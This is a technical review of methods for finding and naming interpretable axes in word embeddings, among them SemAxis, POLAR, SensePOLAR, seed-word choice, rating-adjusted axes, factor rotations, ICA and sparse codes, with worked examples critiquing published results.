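Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, a preprint of an article published in 2022, use nearly the same method as SemAxis. For size, they take *large*, *big* and *huge* at one end and *small*, *little* and *tiny* at the other, subtract each small-word vector from each large-word vector, and average the nine differences. This equals the average of the first three vectors minus the average of the last three, so the axis is the same. But they score words by the dot product instead of the cosine, which can change the order. On the axis (1, 0), words with vectors (1, 1) and (2, 4) have dot products of 1 and 2, but cosines of 0.71 and 0.45.

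A word's dot product with the vector *hot* − *cold* equals its dot product with *hot* minus its dot product with *cold*. If the vectors of *hot* and *cold* have length 1, a score of 0 can therefore mean that the word is equally close to both, as *temperature* might be, or unrelated to either, like *Tuesday*. Projection gives every word a score on every scale, including scales that make no sense for it.

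Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, compute the scores on all scales at once. They look for the multiples of the scale directions that add up to the word's vector:

$$e_1a_1+e_2a_2+\dots+e_Na_N=w$$

The numbers *e₁* to *e_N* become the word's new coordinates. In general they differ from the projections. Suppose there are two scales with the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart, and the word's vector is (0, 1):

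| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0 | 0.87 |
| Solved coordinate | −0.58 | 1.15 |

If the first scale runs from small to large and the second from weak to strong, projection places the word at neutral in size and fairly strong. The solved coordinates place it towards the small end, because 1.15 times the second direction already contains some largeness, which the first coordinate has to cancel. The −0.58 means roughly "smaller than one would expect of something this strong", but few readers would guess that from a column headed "small–large".

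A solved coordinate also depends on which other scales are in the list. This word's coordinate on the first scale is 0 when that scale is used alone, but changes to −0.58 when the second scale is added. Its projection onto the first scale stays at 0 whatever the other scales are. The two methods agree for every word only if all the scale directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

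### More scales than dimensions

Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 pairs of antonyms and embeddings with 300 dimensions. This gives 300 equations with 1,468 unknowns for each word, so there are infinitely many solutions. POLAR uses the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a generalised matrix inverse, to find the solution whose squared coordinates have the smallest sum.

The shortest solution divides a word's score among similar scales. Suppose the list of scales contains the direction (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) once. A word at (1, 0) could have the coordinates 1 and 0 on the two copies, or 3 and −2, but the shortest solution gives it 0.5 on each. A word can therefore score low on a scale because the list also contains a near-synonym of that scale.

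One can work out how large this effect is. If the scale directions cover the whole space, the shortest solution is

$$e_i=a_i\cdot(M^{-1}w),\qquad M=\sum_j a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$$

This is again a projection, but the word vector is first transformed by *M⁻¹*, which shrinks it along directions in which many scales point and stretches it along those in which few do. Adding an exact copy of scale *i* divides its score by 1 + *hᵢ*, where *hᵢ* is *aᵢ · M⁻¹aᵢ*. The *hᵢ* values add up to the number of dimensions, 300, so their average over the 1,468 scales is about 0.20. Adding a copy of a typical POLAR scale would therefore lower that scale's score by about 17%, rather than by half as in the small example.

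POLAR breaks down when the number of scales is close to 300, and Mathew and colleagues leave this region out of their plots. With exactly 300 independent scales, each word has only one possible set of coordinates, which must reproduce its vector exactly. If the scales barely cover some part of the space, words there need huge coordinates whose contributions almost cancel. For example, with the directions (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), the word (0, 1) has the coordinates −9.95 and 10. If the second direction changes slightly to (0.995, −0.1), the coordinates become 9.95 and −10.

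When there are far more scales than dimensions, several scales cover every part of the space. When there are far fewer, the method only has to approximate each word as closely as it can, and the scale directions are less likely to nearly cancel. With random directions in 300 dimensions, the best-covered direction the scales reach is covered about 10 times as well as the worst for 200 scales, typically about 1,000 times for 300, and less than 3 times for 1,468. Real antonym pairs are not random, but the same pattern explains why POLAR worked with 200 scales and with 400 or more, but not with about 300. Projection avoids this problem because it computes each scale's score separately.

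Mathew and colleagues also tried selecting a smaller set of scales as close to right angles to each other as possible. But their formula, as printed, minimises the average dot product, which favours scales that point in opposite directions over scales at right angles.

### What POLAR's tests measured

Mathew and colleagues compared POLAR with the original embeddings on several tasks. The first five rows below show accuracy, and the last two show the correlation with human ratings of word similarity:

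| | word2vec | With POLAR | GloVe | With POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.818 |
| Type of question | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| News about Christianity or atheism | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
| Structure of noun phrases | 0.792 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.757 |
| Analogies | 0.740 | 0.704 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| Similarity, WS353 | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.646 | 0.733 |
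| Similarity, rare words | 0.534 | 0.484 | 0.384 | 0.451 |

The POLAR paper concludes that its method makes an embedding interpretable without much loss of performance. But one should expect similar performance even if the scales have the wrong names. When the scales cover all 300 dimensions, the transformation loses no information, because adding up the scale directions, each weighted by the word's score on that scale, recovers the original vector. Scales made from the differences between 1,468 random pairs of words would preserve the information just as well.

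The similarity results change because POLAR changes the angles between word vectors. The dot product of two POLAR vectors is *w · M⁻¹w′* instead of *w · w′*. This improved GloVe's results on most of the nine similarity datasets and worsened word2vec's on most of them. GloVe may benefit because *M⁻¹* shrinks a few dominant directions that reflect properties such as word frequency more than meaning. If so, the improvement comes from rescaling the space rather than from naming the scales.

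A test with people gives better evidence about the names. For each of 100 random words, three annotators saw ten scales in random order. Five were the scales on which the word had its largest POLAR scores, ignoring the sign, and five came at random from the bottom half. Each annotator chose the five that best described the word. Mathew and colleagues then ranked the scales by the number of annotators who chose them, and calculated how often the top *k* were all among POLAR's five:

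| *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 0.876 | 0.667 | 0.420 | 0.222 | 0.086 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.083 | 0.023 | 0.005 |

POLAR's largest scores therefore tend to fall on relevant scales. But the alternatives were easy to reject because they came from scales on which the word scored low. The test also ignored which end of the scale the word was closer to. An annotator could choose *mobile–stationary* for *phone* even if POLAR had placed the word at the stationary end.

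On average, the annotators agreed on only 2.4 of the five scales. Mathew and colleagues take this as a sign that judgments become subjective after the first two or three. The figure is hard to compare with chance because they don't make clear whether it counts agreement between two annotators or among all three. Two people who each picked five of the ten scales at random would share 2.5 on average, while three people would all share only 1.25.

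Some of the top scales are plainly wrong. The top five for *unlock* include *foolish–intelligent* and *curve–square*, while the annotators preferred *fee–freebie* and *power–weakness*. The first scale for *phone*, *mobile–stationary*, is sensible, but the top five also include *solo–symphonic* and *dumb–philosophical*.

### Separate scales for separate senses

A scale from *right* to *wrong* is ambiguous at one end, because *right* is also the opposite of *left* and a static embedding has one vector for both senses. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) solves this by using word senses as the ends of the scales.

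SensePOLAR takes pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, which provides example sentences for many of them. It runs each sentence through BERT to get the word's contextual vector, and averages the vectors if a sense has several examples. The difference between two opposite senses gives a scale direction, and the rest works as in POLAR, with 1,763 scales for BERT's 768 dimensions. Because BERT's vectors all point in roughly similar directions, SensePOLAR also subtracts the average word's scores when interpreting the results. The word being scored must also appear in a sentence, so *right* gets different scores in a sentence about directions and in one about correct answers.

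Engler and colleagues separate *black–white* as a scale for colour from *black–white* as a scale for ethnicity. *Snow* and *coal* are far apart on the first and close to neutral on the second. In a test, participants saw the top ten scales for a word with two common senses and had to choose the right definition. They identified the correct sense in about 95% of the examples, compared with 50% by chance, but the researchers had picked the examples by hand.

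The SensePOLAR paper also repeated POLAR's test with other common words. The annotators' top scale was again among the five the method chose in 87.6% of cases. For their top two scales, the figure is 55.8% in the results table but about 65% in the text. Replacing BERT's vectors with SensePOLAR's usually lowered performance on language tasks by less than two points, but the score for judging how similar two sentences are fell from 89.0 to 84.2.

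Choosing the right sense doesn't guarantee a sensible score. On the scale from innocent to guilty, *doctor* is close to the guilty end. Engler and colleagues suggest this is because people write more about guilty doctors than about innocent ones. The scale measures how people use the word, which can differ from what they believe about doctors.

### How well projection matches human ratings

Grand and colleagues tested this difference using GloVe vectors and nine categories, including animals, clothing, professions and world cities, most of which contained 50 words. From 17 properties, such as size, danger, cost and gender, they selected those that made sense for each category. For each combination of category and property, 25 people rated every word on a slider from 0 to 100. The ends of the slider were labeled with the same seed words that defined the axis. Grand and colleagues dropped four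 combinations on which raters hardly agreed, such as cities by temperature, leaving 52.

The median correlation between the projections and the average human rating was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. The highest was 0.94, for first names by gender. Some axes failed completely, with correlations of −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors. The result for cities may be due to travel advertisements, which often put words like *cheap* next to the names of expensive cities, so the words around a city's name may not reliably indicate its prices.

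Projection put a median of 65% of word pairs in the same order as people did, where guessing would give 50%. Grand and colleagues report that this is 90% of what human agreement allows, since people typically agreed on 73% of pairs. The 90% figure is inflated because both scores include the 50% expected from guessing. Projection scored 15 points above chance and people scored 23, so projection achieved about two thirds of the possible gain.

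They adjusted the correlation in a similar way, from 0.47 to 0.61, by comparing it with how well one person's ratings correlate with the average of everyone else's (a median of 0.76). A good enough method could match the average better than a typical person does, because one person's ratings contain more noise than the average of 25 people's. So 0.76 is not a real upper limit, and the 0.61 is more useful as a comparison with one typical rater.

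The good results were not due to just a few extreme words. For the 31 combinations with statistically significant results on both measures, removing the ten most extreme words lowered the median correlation from 0.62 to 0.50. Agreement among people also fell, from 0.80 to 0.66, because words in the middle are harder to rate.

Both ends of the scale matter. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto only the "more" end, such as the average of *large*, *big* and *huge*, the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only the "less" end it was 0. Opposites occur in similar contexts, so their vectors share much that has little to do with size. Subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share.

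### The choice of seed words

An and colleagues measured how much the seed words matter by trying to separate positive from negative words. They used AUC, the probability that a random positive word scores higher than a random negative one, written here as a percentage. Guessing gives 50. Ten positive and ten negative seed words together scored 92.2. They then took one word from each list, which gives 100 possible pairs:

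| Seed words | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 78.2 | 67.2 (*happy* and *evil*) |
| One pair, plus each word's ten nearest neighbours | 80.6 | above 71.2 |

The best single pair, *good* and *bad*, scored 92.4, slightly more than all 20 words together. But a researcher building a scale for a new property has no labelled words with which to find the best pair, so using many seed words is safer. Adding their nearest neighbours helps a little, but it can bring in the wrong words, since the neighbours of *good* may include *bad*. The words that people rated highest and lowest in two sentiment dictionaries did worse as seeds, scoring 77.8 and 67.5.

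Seed words can also determine the outcome of a study. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed sets from 18 papers that measured social bias. One set of words for women had *woman*, *she* and *her*, while another had *nun*, *heroine* and *businesswoman*. They trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history books and biographies, and measured how close words for women were to unpleasant words in each. The results for the romance reviews were similar whichever published set they used, but those for the history and biography reviews varied widely, so a researcher would have found a clear difference between the genres with one set and none with another.

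Some word lists already contain the association that researchers want to measure. A list for domestic work included *mom*, so a test of whether domestic work is close to women would partly compare words for women with themselves. A list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*, which brings in body size and age. Other lists fail to distinguish the two ends of the scale. Two surname lists, one meant to represent Black Americans and the other White Americans, both included *harris* and *robinson*.

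Some methods depend on how the seed words are paired. A common one, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the difference within each pair, such as *he* and *she* or *man* and *woman*, and finds the direction that these differences share most strongly. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, so that *he* might go with *woman*, the strong shared direction for gender disappeared. For seed words about social class, shuffling made the shared direction stronger, even though the original pairs were natural opposites such as *richest* and *poorest*. An axis made by subtracting averages doesn't have this problem, because (*he* − *woman*) + (*man* − *she*) equals (*he* − *she*) + (*man* − *woman*).

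Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers find out where a seed list came from, compare its results with those of other lists, and publish every word. Many of the papers they examined used a list because earlier work had used it. They found the words for some studies only in the program code, and in one case could not find the full list.

### Correcting an axis with human ratings

If people have already rated some words, a researcher can use the ratings to adjust the axis. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, first tried using ratings alone. They looked for an axis on which each word's projection was proportional to its rating, apart from a constant. This worked perfectly on the words used to build the axis, but it worked just as well after they shuffled the ratings among the words. Because 50 words give only 50 equations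 and the axis has 300 numbers to adjust, it can fit almost any ratings.

The seed words provide the missing guidance. Erk and Apidianaki minimise

$$\alpha\sum_i\,(w_i\cdot f-c\,y_i-b)^2+(1-\alpha)\,\big(1-\cos(f,d)\big)$$

where *f* is the new axis, *d* is the seed axis, *yᵢ* is the rating of word *i*, and *c* and *b* convert ratings into projections. The first part makes the axis fit the ratings, and the second keeps it close to the seed axis. They also add the seed words to the rated words, with artificial ratings beyond the highest and lowest real ones.

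They tested the method on the properties from Grand and colleagues' study and on how complex or formal a word is. They held back a fifth of the words at a time and measured the share of word pairs in the right order, where guessing gives about 0.5:

| | Seed words only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object properties, GloVe | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Object properties, BERT | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
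| Object properties, RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Complexity, GloVe | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Formality, GloVe | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

With GloVe, the combined method did better than the seed axes on all 50 category-property combinations not used for tuning. The gain averaged 27.3 points for the fifth where the seed axes did worst and 1.7 points for the fifth where they did best. For example, the score for sports by speed rose from 0.46 to 0.78. For complexity and formality, the combined method did slightly worse than the seed words.

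The measure probably exaggerates the gains, though. It compares each held-back word both with other held-back words and with the words used to fit the axis. If the axis orders all the fitted words correctly but has no information about a new word and places it in the middle, it will still order that word correctly against about 75% of the fitted words on average. A seed axis doesn't have this advantage because it wasn't fitted to those words.

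The prediction errors support the same conclusion. The ratings have a variance of 1, so always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. The combined method's error was 0.7 with GloVe, a modest improvement. With BERT it was 2.0, worse than guessing the average, even though the method put 71% of pairs in the right order. A fairer comparison would count only pairs in which both words are new.

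Some errors remain after the correction. On a seed axis for animal size, *mammoth* scored far too high, perhaps because the word also means "huge". Both kinds of axis ranked *ant* too high, and both placed hats too high when ranking clothes by wealth.

### Many scales, few directions

If a few factors explain most of people's answers on Osgood's scales, embedding axes with different names may also measure much the same thing.

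Scales may overlap even when their axes in SemAxis look nearly unrelated. An and colleagues built 732 axes from antonym pairs in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. The cosine between two axes, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.062, compared with 0.046 for random directions in 300 dimensions. But they had removed pairs that were too similar, and an axis from a single pair contains a lot that has nothing to do with the scale, which can hide a real overlap. Even among Grand and colleagues' nine difference vectors for the same property, the cosine between one vector and the average of the other eight averaged only 0.53.

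Axes at right angles can also give correlated scores. If most words in a plane lie near the line y = x, their scores on the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) will be almost equal. It is therefore necessary to check both the angle between the axes and the correlation between the scores.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, placed 301 words on 28 scales, each defined by ten antonym pairs, using the static input vectors of Google's Gemma 3 language models. The correlations between the words' scores and ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The three directions that captured the most variation in the scores accounted for 40 to 55% of it, compared with 11% if the 28 scales had been independent.

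The strongest direction ran from bad to good, like Osgood's Evaluation. The second ran from *blank* to *colorful* and from *bland* to *savory*, which Kozlowski and colleagues describe as vibrancy rather than Potency. The third roughly matched Activity. Scales that people rated similarly tended to have similar directions in the model, with a correlation of 0.76 in the 12-billion-parameter version.

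Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the study with 32 scales and 360 words in the inner layers of two Llama models, instead of at the input. Three directions captured more than 70% of the variation in the words' scores. For the axes themselves, three directions captured more than 45% of the variation in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 9% if the axes were independent. The scores overlap more than the axes do, as one would expect if the words themselves vary mainly in a few directions.

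These overlaps affect what the models write. In the 2025 study, Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word's vector along one scale and asked the model to rate the word on another. Moving *winter* towards *beautiful* made the model more likely to call winter kind. The closer two scales were in direction, the larger the effect, up to about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. The 2026 study found the same pattern in the inner layers. In the larger Llama model, the effects on both the intended scale and the other scales were much smaller.

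A correlation with human ratings is weak evidence that an axis measures the specific quality it is named after. An axis from cruel to kind could predict people's ratings of kindness mainly because it overlaps with the axis from bad to good. A simple check is whether the bad–good axis predicts the same ratings equally well.

Removing the overlap between scales can make the scores less like human judgments. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the Gemma vectors, the average correlation with the survey fell by about 20%. Apart from differences in length, a whitened score is *a · (Σ⁻¹w)*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary. This has the same form as POLAR's score, with Σ in place of *M*. Kozlowski and colleagues did not test POLAR, but their result suggests that plain projection is better for estimating how people would rate a word. Overlap also means that removing a single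 axis, such as gender, from an embedding removes part of every scale that overlaps with it.

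## Finding axes in the data and labelling them afterwards

Category axes and scales between opposites both start with a name. Researchers can also derive axes from the word vectors and name them afterwards, which can reveal themes that nobody thought to list, such as ships, first names or words from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

### The directions in which words spread most

The singular value decomposition (SVD), which also solves the Procrustes problem, gives the simplest choice of axes. It factors the table of word vectors *W* as *UΣVᵀ*, where *V* is orthogonal. The first dimension of the rotated table *WV* is the direction along which the words' squared scores add up to the largest total. The second has the largest total among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. If we first subtract the average vector from every word vector, this is principal component analysis (PCA).

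To test whether retraining reproduces these axes, Zobnin trained fastText twice on Russian Wikipedia and counted how many of the 50 highest and 50 lowest words in each dimension the two runs shared. For the first part of the dimensions, the overlap was much larger after the rotation than before it, and the dimensions came out in almost the same order. Later dimensions matched less well because their singular values were nearly equal. If words spread equally far in two directions, they also spread equally far in every direction between them, so a tiny change in the vectors can turn the axes by a large angle.

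A dimension with a wide spread isn't necessarily meaningful. Some of Zobnin's dimensions grouped surnames, place names or fairy-tale characters, but others grouped function words, capitalised words from the start of sentences, or words with stray non-breaking spaces.

### Letting labelled words choose the direction

SVD makes no use of what people know about the words. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, choose the first axis with the help of words that already have labels, such as positive and negative. Their method, DensRay, considers every pair of labelled words *v* and *w*. A good axis *q* should separate two words with different labels and keep two words with the same label together, so DensRay looks for the *q* of length 1 that maximises

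$$\alpha_{\neq}\sum_{\text{different labels}}\big(q\cdot(v-w)\big)^2-\alpha_{=}\sum_{\text{same label}}\big(q\cdot(v-w)\big)^2$$

The constants α set the weight of the two sums. The whole expression equals *qᵀAq*, where the matrix *A* depends only on the differences *v − w*. The best *q* is the eigenvector of *A* with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software computes directly. An earlier method, Densifier, used the size of each difference instead of its square. That version has no direct solution, so Densifier searches for the answer in small steps. Its performance also dropped sharply on some training lists. In DensRay, the other dimensions are at right angles to *q* and to each other, so the whole transformation is a rotation.

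If the two groups have the same number of words and the two constants are equal, DensRay gives a familiar result. The spread within the groups adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out, which leaves

$$A \propto \delta\delta^{\mathsf T},\qquad \delta=\bar v_{+}-\bar v_{-}$$

The best direction is then δ, the difference between the two groups' average vectors. This is the axis SemAxis computes from seed words. If the groups differ in size, the spread generally doesn't cancel, and the axis can point in a different direction from δ.

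Dufter and Schütze used the axes to predict how positive or how concrete unseen words are. They scored the predictions by Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Averaged over eight tests, DensRay scored 0.581 and Densifier 0.580, so about 79% of pairs were in the right order. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that also learns one direction, did better at 0.618. Logistic regression likewise beat Ficsor and Berend's category axes, and in both comparisons the better method was the one that adjusts all the weights together.

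### A total that no rotation can change

Zobnin's measure of interpretability has the same total after any rotation, and the proof is short. Let every word vector have length 1, and let *W_{ik}* be the value of word *i* on dimension *k*. The measure for dimension *k* is

$$\text{interp}_k(W)=\sum_{i,j}W_{ik}\,W_{jk}\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

It is high when similar words have similar values on the dimension. If *A* now stands for *WᵀW*, this sum is the *k*-th number on the diagonal of *A²*. Adding up all the dimensions therefore gives the trace of *A²*, which is the sum of its diagonal. A rotation *Q* replaces *W* with *WQ* and *A²* with *QᵀA²Q*. A trace stays the same when the last matrix in a product moves to the front, so

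$$\text{tr}(Q^{\mathsf T}A^2Q)=\text{tr}(QQ^{\mathsf T}A^2)=\text{tr}(A^2)$$

One can also see this without matrices. For any two words, the products *W_{ik}W_{jk}* sum to *w_i · w_j* over all dimensions. The total is therefore the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of words, and rotation does not change cosines.

The invented vectors for *cat*, *dog* and *car*, shortened to length 1, show how a rotation redistributes the total. The last row gives a different measure, the sum of the fourth powers of all the numbers in the vectors.

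| | Original | Rotated by 45° | SVD axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zobnin's measure, first dimension | 2.92 | 1.06 | 4.00 |
| Zobnin's measure, second dimension | 2.08 | 3.94 | 1.00 |
| Total | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 1.62 | 2.88 | 2.71 |

SVD gives the first axis as much of the total as possible, which leaves less for the others. Zobnin's measure is higher for dimensions along which many words spread, whether or not a reader could name them. After the 45° rotation, a reader might label the first dimension "vehicles", but its value is only 1.06 because just one of the three words lies along it.

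The proof works because a word's values on a dimension enter the measure only in products of two. Most other measures don't have this form. The word intrusion test depends on which words rank highest, and a rotation can make the top words on every dimension more coherent at once. The sum of fourth powers also changes under rotation, from 1.62 to 2.88 in the example. So on Zobnin's measure one axis can improve only if another gets worse, but this isn't true of measures in general.

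### Rotations from factor analysis

Fourth powers are useful because their sum is larger when a vector's length is concentrated in a few dimensions. The squared values of a vector of length 1 add up to 1 in any rotation. The fourth powers add up to 1 if a single dimension carries the whole length, but to only 1/300 if 300 dimensions share it equally. Maximising the sum of fourth powers therefore favours axes on which each word has a few large values and many small ones. Psychologists developed this rotation, called quartimax, for factor analysis, which reduces the answers to a questionnaire to a few underlying factors. Varimax is the best known of the related rotations they developed for the same purpose.

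Park and colleagues illustrate the idea with six survey questions for engineering students, three about solving problems and three about interest in the subject. Before rotation, all six have values between 0.63 and 0.80 on the first factor, so that factor has no obvious name. After rotation, the problem-solving questions have values of 0.83 to 0.89 on one factor and about 0.15 on the other, and the interest questions show the reverse.

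They then applied the same rotations to word vectors. Their criterion penalises two kinds of complexity, where λ is a number in the rotated table:

$$(1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_{j\neq l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2+\kappa\sum_j\sum_{i\neq h}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{hj}^2$$

The first part grows when a word has large values on several dimensions, and the second grows when a dimension has large values for several words. Quartimax sets κ to 0. Varimax sets it to 1 divided by the number of words, which is almost 0 for a vocabulary of 306,491. The distance ratios, which compare an intruder's distance from the top words with the distances among those words, were:

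| | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original dimensions | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Quartimax | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Varimax | 1.48 | 1.29 |
| Parsimax (κ = 0.001) | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Factor parsimony (κ = 1) | 1.30 | 1.10 |

Factor parsimony barely helps, perhaps because it ignores whether a word has several large values. The other rotations make a visible difference. One randomly chosen dimension of the original skip-gram vectors had the top words *householder*, *asked*, *indicted*, *there* and *ethnic*. After a parsimax rotation, another randomly chosen dimension had *twitter*, *facebook*, *youtube*, *myspace* and *internet*. As in Musil and Mareček's study, themes tended to appear at only one end of a dimension. After parsimax, the ratios at the two ends had a correlation of −0.73, so a dimension with a coherent top usually had a less coherent bottom.

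Park and colleagues also tried oblique rotations, which don't keep the axes at right angles. These gave lower distance ratios than the corresponding true rotations and changed the cosines. With skip-gram, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.37 to about 0.42, while accuracy on grammatical analogies fell from 65% to about 62%.

Statisticians long doubted that rotating the axes could reveal anything real. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that if the underlying factors follow bell curves, every rotation fits the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) that bell curves are a special case. A cloud of points made from independent bell curves of equal width looks the same from every angle. If the factors are independent but don't follow bell curves, the cloud looks different from different angles,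 and these differences can reveal the directions of the factors. When Rohe and Zeng plotted 300,000 *New York Times* articles by the words they contain, the points formed streaks running outwards from the centre, and varimax rotated the axes to lie along them.

Rohe and Zeng's condition for varimax is that the factors have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. They prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time meets this condition. A theme such as cars, which concerns only a few words, should therefore be the kind of factor that varimax can find.

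Word2vec's vectors can be rotated freely, but the cloud of words keeps its shape in every rotation, so that shape can still suggest axes. Calling these the "true" axes assumes that the themes are independent, which themes in language rarely are.

### Independent component analysis, step by step

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for such axes. It first centres the vectors by subtracting their average. It then whitens them, usually by rotating them to the PCA axes and dividing each dimension by its standard deviation. Rotating whitened vectors doesn't change their variances or correlations, so these can't determine which rotation to use. In the last step, ICA searches for the rotation that makes the scores on each axis as far from a bell curve as possible.

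The last step works because mixing independent quantities produces something closer to a bell curve. Suppose a "cars" feature is 1 for one word in a hundred and 0 for the rest. Its kurtosis is 98, which is 95 above that of a bell curve. Now suppose an "Italian" feature is equally rare and independent of the first. After both have been scaled to a variance of 1, an axis at an angle θ between them exceeds the bell curve's kurtosis by

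$$95\,(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$$

This is 95 if the axis lies along one of the features, but only 47.5 if it lies halfway between two of them. An equal mixture of 300 such features would exceed the bell curve by just 0.3. ICA therefore undoes the mixing by looking for axes along which the values are far from a bell curve. The fourth powers in this formula also explain why ICA and varimax are closely related.

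*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* applied ICA to 300-dimensional word2vec vectors and named each axis after the word with the highest value on it. *Ferrari* has large values on two axes, *cars* and *italian*, and *kurosawa* has large values on *film* and *japanese*. These labels describe a word only approximately. *Maserati* would fit *cars* and *italian* just as well, so the other 298 values have to distinguish it from *ferrari*. Still, a few values contain much of the information. When the researchers kept each word's largest values and set the rest to zero, the ICA vectors did better on average than the PCA and varimax vectors on analogies and word similarity, regardless of how many values were kept.

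The paper's word intrusion scores were calculated with the distance ratio, without human judges, and only for English vectors. ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26, PCA 1.13 and another form of whitening 1.04. All four versions are whitened and so are rotations of one another, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate embeddings. ICA also ranked above ordinary dimensions in Musil and Mareček's test, which used human judges.

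ICA removes more of the arbitrariness of word vectors than PCA does. word2vec's vectors can be rotated or stretched without changing how well the model fits the corpus, but stretching changes the PCA axes. ICA's whitening step undoes the stretching, so ICA should give the same result for every equally good solution, apart from the order and sign of the axes. However, whitening also changes the cosines between word vectors.

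### The same axes in seven languages

The paper's larger claim is that these axes are nearly universal. The researchers ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with 50,000 words in each, then used translations to match axes across the languages. The best matches included axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. Axes from fastText also matched axes from BERT and from several image-recognition models.

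The picture that makes this case shows the 100 best-matching axes out of 300, and only the top five English words on each axis with their translations. A stricter test asks whether an English word's nearest neighbour among the words of another language is its translation. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over five European languages, before and after random rotation and stretching of the vectors:

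| | Original vectors | Randomly transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | 85.0 | 18.7 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 |

ICA does far better than PCA and, as expected, the transformation hardly affects its results. On the original vectors, Procrustes finds more than four times as many translations as ICA. The paper concludes that ICA performs comparably to methods that, like Procrustes, learn from translations. For these vectors, that is true only after the transformation has worsened the Procrustes result.

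### Do the axes come back on a second run?

ICA usually starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step, so two runs on the same vectors can end with different axes. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) therefore ran ICA ten times on each of the English, Japanese and Chinese fastText embeddings. Each run produced 300 axes, and they grouped the 3,000 axes for each language into 300 clusters by correlation. If every run finds the same axis, its ten copies form a tight cluster. A cluster's quality index is the average correlation among its members, ignoring signs, minus their average correlation with all other axes.

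The index exceeded 0.8 for 118 of the 300 English clusters, 104 of the Chinese and 64 of the Japanese. Li and colleagues chose 0.8 because the values dropped clearly at that point. By this standard, about 60% of the English axes are not reliable enough to name, even when the word vectors stay the same.

They then looked for matching axes in the three languages. They took the 118 best axes from each, including 54 Japanese and 14 Chinese axes that had missed the threshold. Of these 354 axes, 120 fell into 47 groups, of which 26 contained all three languages and 21 contained two. The statistical test showed that the matches were unlikely to be chance, but not that they were close. In a test on tens of thousands of words, a correlation of 0.15 was enough to count as significant, and two axes with that correlation share only about 2% of their variance.

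Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the word lists in a group had the same meaning. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was

$$\kappa=\frac{0.702-0.531}{1-0.531}=0.364$$

Here 0.702 is how often two judges agreed on average, and 0.531 is how often they would have agreed by chance. Li and colleagues conclude that the axes agree fairly well with human judgement. But kappa measures only how much the judges agree with each other. It would have been 1 if all five had rejected the same 40 groups and accepted the same seven. The chance figure of 0.531 implies that the judges accepted about 62% or about 38% of what they saw, and kappa is the same in both cases.

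"Universal" can therefore mean only that some broad themes recur across languages. The 26 groups make up 9% of the 300 axes in each language, and at most 41% of the 64 reliable Japanese ones. They include religion, film, mathematics and the army, which are likely to appear in any large collection of modern text. Corpora that cover the same subjects could produce this overlap whatever the languages are like. The evidence also comes mainly from one family of embeddings, because Li and colleagues could not get ICA to work on BERT with the small amount of parallel text they had.

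### Sparse codes

A rotation can't create more axes than the embedding has dimensions, and language surely has more than 300 themes. Sparse codes get around this limit by giving each word a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The usual way is to look for a dictionary *D* of directions and a code *aᵢ* for each word vector *xᵢ* that minimise

$$\sum_i\|x_i-a_iD\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\|a_i\|_1$$

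The first part of the training objective keeps the weighted sum of directions close to the word's vector. The second penalizes the total size of the numbers in the codes, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Non-negative sparse embeddings, which Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced in 2012, also prevent these numbers from being negative. Each word is then a sum of themes with nothing subtracted, which is easier to read.

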